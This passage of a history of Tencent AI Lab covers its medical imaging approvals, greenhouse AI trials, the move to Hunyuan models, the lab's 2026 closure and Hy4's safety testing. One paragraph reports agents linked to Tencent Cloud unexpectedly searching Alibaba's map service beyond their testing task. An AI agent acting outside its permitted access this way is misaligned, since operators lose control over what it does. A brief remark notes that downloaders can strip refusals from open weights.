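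The project started in 2018, and by April 2020 China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, had registered the microscope for clinical use. Tencent called it the first smart microscope that Chinese hospitals could use clinically, as Liao (2020) reported in *Tencent-Developed First Chinese Smart Microscope Gets Nod for Clinical Use*. The company presented it as an aid for China's 15,000 pathologists, a workforce it thought was nearly 100,000 short. This is the clearest example of an AI Lab medical project becoming a registered product. However, Tencent's announcement, as Liao reported it, included no accuracy figures.

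By November 2023 Tencent also had approval for three AI imaging products in Class III, China's category for the highest-risk medical devices:

- The pneumonia software analyses CT scans. In 2020, doctors from Zhongnan Hospital used it in examining more than 24,000 patients at Lei Shen Shan, an emergency hospital in Wuhan.
- The glaucoma software looks for signs of damage to the optic nerve in photographs of the back of the eye, and suggests whether a patient needs further tests. The Miying team developed it with Beijing Tongren Hospital, and the regulator approved it in August 2022. Pandaily's *Tencent Granted Approval for Innovative Medical Device* adds that it also checks whether a photograph is good enough to use.
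- The colon software takes the video from an endoscope and marks suspected polyps, growths that can become cancerous. It leaves the doctor's original picture unchanged. The regulator approved it in June 2023, after two similar products from other companies, according to TechNode's *Tencent's AI-assisted diagnosis software receives approval from NMPA* (2023).

China Daily reports that the glaucoma software reduced missed diagnoses by 20% in clinical trials, and that the colon software helped doctors find over 20% more polyps. It does not give the number of patients or the starting rates, so it's hard to tell how large these improvements were.

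The oesophageal system was still not among the three more than five years after Tencent advertised its 90% detection rate. The glaucoma and colon approvals also went to Tencent Healthcare, a separate Tencent company, not AI Lab. Under the rules described in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), software that helps with medical decisions belongs in Class III if its algorithm is not yet mature, so companies still have to follow the same demanding route.

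Miying spread beyond trials, but in a different form from the one Tencent first promoted. Health workers used the glaucoma software to screen rural residents in Yudu County, Jiangxi province. The medical device company Mindray worked with Tencent on a machine that analyses blood cells, and more than 400 hospitals had installed it by late 2023, including some in Italy and Spain. Tencent had also added a service that lets patients store their scans online and share them between hospitals, according to AuntMinnie's *Tencent debuts AI lab, cloud image sharing service*. More recently, Jiangsu Provincial People's Hospital launched an AI imaging and "virtual doctor" system with Tencent, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). None of this shows how often doctors follow the software's advice or whether patients do better as a result.

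### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

The lab's farming work had a better outside test than Miying did at its launch. In 2018 Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands held the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which teams used AI to grow cucumbers remotely. AI Lab researchers led one team, iGrow, with the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Science. Tencent also funded the contest, but there is little reason to suspect favouritism, because the organisers stated that the funders had no role in the study's design or analysis, and a team led by Microsoft researchers won.

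*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the set-up. Each of the five teams had an identical 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment for about four months. For comparison, commercial Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment, choosing the settings themselves with the help of an ordinary climate computer. The university's staff did the pruning and harvesting in all six. Profit counted for 50% of a team's score, sustainability for 20%, and a jury's rating of the algorithm for 30%.

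The teams exchanged sensor readings and settings with the greenhouse every five minutes. iGrow was the only team that added no sensors. Because real data was scarce, it first trained a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated greenhouse. The agent used a learned model to predict how the greenhouse would respond to different settings, and chose the ones with the highest expected profit. Human-written rules corrected extreme settings and determined how many leaves to remove, so the system was not fully autonomous.

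The organisers published these results, in euros per square metre:

| Team | Income | Costs | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoma (Microsoft) | 49.60 | 24.82 | 24.78 |
| Dutch growers | 43.94 | 22.76 | 21.18 |
| iGrow (Tencent) | 42.95 | 22.92 | 20.03 |
| The Croperators | 42.82 | 25.67 | 17.15 |
| AiCU | 36.21 | 21.11 | 15.10 |
| deep_greens | 31.88 | 24.50 | 7.38 |

iGrow came second in the contest, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers beat Tencent and Intel in autonomous greenhouse competition* reported, and received the jury's highest score for its AI strategy. It still earned 5% less than the growers. With only one compartment per team, a gap that small could easily be chance. The profits also leave out the cost of the greenhouse and its equipment, which was the same for everyone.

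Sonoma won mainly by giving its plants more artificial light. iGrow harvested about 36 kilograms of cucumbers per square metre, and the organisers estimated from simulations that it would have reached about 40 with Sonoma's lighting. The growers would also have earned more with Sonoma's lighting and planting methods. Sonoma's win is better evidence for the value of light than for machine learning, because Sonoma relied on a strategy that experts had written by hand. The contest was too short for its system to keep learning.

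AI did better in the second challenge, in which teams grew cherry tomatoes for six months. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues found in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (2020) that all five AI-supported teams beat the human growers. iGrow was not one of those teams, but the lab used data from the contest in its next project.

### iGrow in Liaoning

AI Lab and two Chinese universities developed a new version of iGrow and tested it on tomatoes in Liaoyang, a city in Liaoning province. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *iGrow*, treat running a greenhouse as a series of decisions with a reward after each one. If Rₜ is the value of the crop minus costs up to time t, the reward for the next step is Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ. The rewards over a season therefore add up to the final profit. The system works in a loop:

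1. It collects 14 measurements covering the weather, the indoor climate, the growth of the plants and the yield so far.
2. A simulator made of three neural networks predicts what will happen under different settings. One predicts the indoor climate an hour ahead, another predicts plant growth from the climate, and the last predicts each day's yield from the growth.
3. A search algorithm tries out plans in the simulator and selects the most profitable.
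4. The greenhouse equipment applies the plan's settings for temperature, light, irrigation and carbon dioxide.
5. New measurements correct the simulator, and the search runs again.

For the search, the researchers compared reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm, which generates many complete plans, keeps the best and combines or alters them to make new ones. In simulation, reinforcement learning produced 29% more profit than the strategy of the second challenge's winners, and the genetic algorithm produced 286% more. A season had nearly 4,000 steps, and the researchers thought that reinforcement learning was poor at estimating the effects of decisions over such a long period. They used the genetic algorithm in the real greenhouses in Liaoning, rather than the reinforcement learning that had worked so well in Honor of Kings.

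The 286% gain deserves caution, because a search algorithm can exploit a simulator's errors. When the researchers compared simulators' profit predictions with the winning team's real profits, an older simulator built on expert rules came closer than their own. This makes the tests on real tomatoes much more important.

The first pilot ran from October 2019 to March 2020. Two greenhouses controlled by iGrow earned an average of about €500 more than one run by planting experts. The second, from March to July 2020, compared seven iGrow greenhouses with two run by experts. The yield was 10.15% higher with iGrow, at 12,224 kilograms per greenhouse against 11,098. Profit was 92.70% higher, at €2,888 against €1,499. The difference in profit was much larger than the difference in yield because costs were almost the same and the iGrow tomatoes sold for more.

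The exact profit figure is uncertain. Multiplying the reported yields by the reported average prices gives an increase of about 60%. The timing of sales may explain the difference, since the iGrow greenhouses finished harvesting a week earlier. The advantage is large on either calculation, but the comparison relies on two expert-run greenhouses in one season.

Both groups also used the same equipment, and its depreciation cost €1,712 per greenhouse, more than the experts earned in profit. The trial therefore suggests that iGrow is worthwhile for growers who already own a modern automated greenhouse, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary tomato farmer should buy such a greenhouse.

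There seems to be no published count of farms that adopted iGrow after the pilots. Tencent continued to support the challenge, and the third edition drew 46 teams from 24 countries to its online round (Wageningen University & Research, *Team 'Koala' winner of first phase Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*). In the fourth, every team produced a successful autonomous harvest with only minor adjustments (Wageningen University & Research, *Winner 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced*).

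Commercial use has come more slowly. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) describes autonomous control of climate and irrigation as proven in experiments and "coming within reach of commercial practice". The lab still listed agriculture as an application area when Tencent closed it in March 2026. The Liaoning pilots remain the strongest published evidence that the lab's methods worked on a farm.

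## The move to large models and the end of the lab, 2022–2026

In 2018 Zhang Tong, then the lab's director, estimated that natural speech by AI was "probably 15 years away", or about 2033. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon holding fluent written conversations with it. Spoken conversation followed within two years. Zhang's estimate was roughly a decade too late, whether he meant written or spoken conversation. The lab had planned its research on similar expectations, with language as one of four fields that would advance in parallel.

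### Why one model strained the plan

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, so one model can translate, answer questions and write code. Researchers can also turn images and sound into tokens and feed them to the same network. Under the lab's plan, vision, speech and language each had their own specialists and systems. Separate systems became harder to justify once a shared model could do much of that work.

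Training such a model is also expensive. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens. When Tencent launched its Hunyuan model in September 2023, it gave figures of more than 100 billion parameters and more than 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

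A GPU sustaining 125 trillion operations a second would need about 2.7 million hours for this. Juewu took about 108,000 GPU-hours, a twenty-fifth as many. The comparison is rough, since GPUs differ and Juewu also used many CPUs. But a company that splits its GPUs among many Juewu-sized projects may not have enough left to train one competitive language model.

### Hunyuan takes over

Tencent had started to centralise its AI business before ChatGPT. In 2021 it made its cloud arm the only unit selling its AI services, but several teams continued to do the research.

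Hunyuan also brought the research together. Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, presented the model at its launch, and the company said more than 50 of its products were using or testing it. AI Lab contributed, but it's unclear how much. Its deputy director, Yu Dong, worked on text and multimodal generation, in which a model produces images or sound as well as text, according to Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025).

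The Heart of Machines reported that in June 2024 Jiang replaced Zhang Zhengyou as director of AI Lab, while Zhang stayed in charge of Robotics X. Jiang was closely involved in Hunyuan, so the appointment looks like a step towards merging the lab with Hunyuan, though the lab remained separate for another 21 months.

Tencent also wanted better products. Its chat assistant, Yuanbao, had launched in May 2024 and was competing with ByteDance's fast-growing assistant, Doubao. In early 2025 Tencent moved Yuanbao into the Cloud and Smart Industries Group to improve how it developed and ran the product, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025). In February 2025 Tencent added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Yuanbao. Its product teams could now get a strong model from outside, which weakened the case for a central lab to supply them with technology.

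TEG, the lab's parent division, set up departments for large language models and multimodal models in April 2025. In December it added three more, for AI infrastructure, AI data and the data computing platform. Tencent also appointed Yao Shunyu, a 27-year-old former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist. He reported to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, and led the infrastructure and language-model teams.

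At the end of December, Pandaily, citing the outlet AI Emergence, reported that Yu Dong had left for personal career reasons. Tencent had not responded officially. Yu was the lab's most senior speech researcher and left during the reorganisation, but none of the reports gives it as the cause.

### What the lab was studying in 2025

By then some of the lab's researchers were working on much the same problems as Hunyuan. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, asked whether a language model could improve its reasoning without any questions or answers from people. The team came from the lab's Seattle branch and three American universities. It made two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trained them in turn:

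1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct.
2. The Challenger receives a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of the ten match, the reward is 1. If nine match, it is only 0.2, because the question was too easy. The Challenger also loses reward for repeating itself.
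3. The system keeps questions on which three to seven answers match, and rewards the Solver for giving the most common answer.
4. The cycle starts again with the improved Solver.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests had risen from 42.58 to 49.07. Its score on general reasoning tests also rose by 7.54 points, although it had trained only on mathematics.

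The method resembles the self-play behind Fine Art and Juewu, but it lacks the clear result that a game provides. A Solver that makes the same mistake six times out of ten will train on that mistake. As the questions got harder, the accuracy of the answers the system treated as correct fell from 79% to 63%, measured against a stronger model's answers. The method did improve the model, but this decline makes it doubtful that it could keep doing so for long.

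Agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Many research agents depended on paid services, so Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from the lab built *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*, which was open and mostly free to run. A main agent divides a task and passes parts of it to other agents that browse the web or read files. Each acts by writing short Python programs. The system can check its work and try again, or make several attempts and choose between them. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it beat two earlier open agents from Alibaba, WebDancer and WebSailor, on GAIA, a test of questions that require web searches and other tools.

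In both projects the researchers trained versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, rather than Hunyuan. This shows that Tencent was doing language-model research outside its main model team, which a company short of GPUs could easily have seen as duplication. It doesn't necessarily mean that the lab and the Hunyuan team were on bad terms, since academics often choose Qwen because it makes results easy to compare.

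### The closure

Tencent announced the closure of AI Lab to staff on Friday, 20 March 2026. The internal notice, which Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) describes, included these changes:

- Some of the lab's staff moved to the Hunyuan team under Yao Shunyu.
- The head of the multimodal department would report to Lu Shan, the president of TEG.
- Jiang Jie stopped running the lab. The Heart of Machines adds that he kept his other management duties.
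- The lab's centre for collaboration between industry and universities stayed open.

It is unclear how many people moved or what happened to the rest. *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the core research and development staff went to the language-model department. That fits the notice, but neither account covers the people who worked on medicine, greenhouses or games.

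Caixin says the purpose was to sharpen Tencent's focus in an intensifying AI race. The reports do not quote a reason from the notice or mention poor research as a cause.

A shortage of computing power is another plausible reason. A Hunyuan researcher told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Yao had repeatedly pressed executives for more. Cheng reports that Yao wanted to concentrate both staff and computing on foundation models, which are large general models that can be adapted for many uses. Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, against 126 billion at Alibaba in the financial year to March 2026. These totals cover much more than AI, so they are weak evidence alone. Together with the researcher's account, they make it likely that Tencent could no longer easily spare computing power for a separate lab, but this is an inference.

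### Hy3 and Hy4

The Hunyuan team had begun rebuilding its infrastructure in February, a month before the closure. According to Tencent Technical Engineering's *Tencent Hunyuan Launches Hy3 Preview* (2026), one of the team's principles was to avoid "specialization" by developing reasoning, dialogue, code and tool use together. This was nearly the opposite of the lab's division into fields.

Tencent's new models, called Hy, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The number of parameters active for each token largely determines the cost of running the model. The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once.

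| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | 23 April | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy3 | 6 July | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1 million |

The releases came 53 to 74 days apart, close to the two-month cycle that IT168's *腾讯混元 Hy4 preview发布，稳居开源模型第一梯队* (2026) describes. The team releases a preview, collects users' feedback and uses it for the full version. About a month before Hy3's release, a faulty batch of data hurt the model's performance, and Yao reportedly told the team that anyone who let it happen again would be out.

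In July Tencent merged the multimodal and language-model teams into one foundation model department under Yao. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) notes that Tencent had yet to stand out in multimodal AI. Four months later, Hy4 became the first model in the series to understand images. It can also operate a computer through the graphical interface.

Hy4 is a strong model, but not one of the very best. It ranked second among Chinese models in a tally by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). In Tencent's published results it trailed GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and the company acknowledged that the model was far behind the leading closed models, especially in advanced mathematics, long programming tasks and questions about images (智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026)).

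The evidence for Tencent's more favourable comparisons is weaker. Tencent had 213 financial professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, judge models on 579 tasks without knowing which model produced each answer. Hy4 scored 3.04 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 2.97. Tencent gave no margin of error, so the 0.07 gap may mean very little. Tencent also reported improvements of 19.1% and 9.8% over the preview in two game development tests but, as Dotson (2026) points out in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, did not release the underlying scores.

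Under Yao the team stopped training models to do well on public leaderboards. It told users in a Reddit session that it had left out some common tests because models already scored close to the maximum, and that it used newer, harder ones. This is reasonable, but internal tests are a poor substitute for tests that outsiders can repeat. In the same session the team admitted that Hy4 "overthinks" and writes less well than it should, as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports.

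### Safety evaluations

By November 2026 Tencent was testing whether a language model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2017 Yu Dong had thought speech and language were less risky than other fields of AI.

Tencent filtered material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). It kept defensive material, such as how to find and fix software flaws. Tencent said its own security specialists had found no sign that the model raised the risk of hacking. On biology, it said Hy4 could not turn basic knowledge into usable laboratory instructions and was far below the threshold for high risk.

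On 20 November Tencent released Hy4's weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone could download and run the model. It also published a system card describing the model's safety tests, their results and the known risks (凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026)).

Filtering suits an open model better than only training it to refuse requests, because people who download the weights can often remove the refusals. But they can also train the missing material back in. Tencent released a base version of the model, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) mentions resources for further training. Defensive skill also overlaps with attack skill, since both start with finding a flaw. The filter probably makes misuse harder, but some coverage overstated its effect by saying that Tencent removed the model's hacking abilities.

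In October of that year, Tencent disclosed that agents connected with Tencent Cloud had behaved unexpectedly and searched for information in Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent was using the agents to test other companies' models. It said that its Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to control agents' internet access more tightly. A system card for one model would not have covered this problem, which concerned how Tencent deployed agents running on other models.

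### Broad research abandoned, or moved?

At a Tencent conference on 5 June 2026, Yao set out three priorities: improving model training, turning the technology into useful products, and looking for new research paradigms. 钛媒体's *姚顺雨：需要建立长期AGI组织 ，腾讯AI下半场主攻三方向* adds that Yao wanted a long-term organisation in China devoted to artificial general intelligence. Yao also called for patience and honesty about shortcomings, according to Deng (2026) in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*.

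The old plan had also connected research to products, and general intelligence was probably among its aims in 2018. The main change was the order of work. AI Lab had started with several fields and looked for uses in several industries, while Yao started with one model and expected the uses to follow. Medicine and agriculture were not among his stated priorities.

One reading is that Tencent gave up broad research. Only some of the lab's staff are known to have moved to Hunyuan, and there seems to be no report of which team, if any, took over its greenhouse work or tFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The remaining research was under strong commercial pressure. A Yuanbao product manager told 36Kr that nobody would pay for image recognition when there were so many free alternatives, but that people would pay for help with documents and reports. Han Hu, who led research on multimodal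 understanding, reportedly resigned in July.

The other reading is that the research continued inside one team. Cheng reports that Hu's former group might turn to world models, which predict how an environment will change, much as iGrow's simulator did for greenhouses. Tencent's game developers helped train Hy4, which the Hunyuan team used to build open models for biological cells and physics. Yao also planned an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. 智东西 reports that Hy4, used with a research agent, sped up the training of smaller models by 20.1%.

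The second reading better fits the work on language, images and decision-making. The first better fits agriculture, where the lab had run the trials itself. Medicine is less clear, because Tencent Healthcare already held the approvals for some of the Miying products and did not need AI Lab to keep selling them. Researchers also lost a place to study questions that were not needed for a product or the main model. Yao's third priority could restore some of that freedom, depending on how much computing power he gives it.

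Tencent still writes on its website about bringing AI to "everyone, everywhere". The lab never settled whether its slogan meant technology that anyone could use freely, but Hy4's licence allows commercial use and modification. However, the preview's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*), so most people will use the model through an app or a cloud service.
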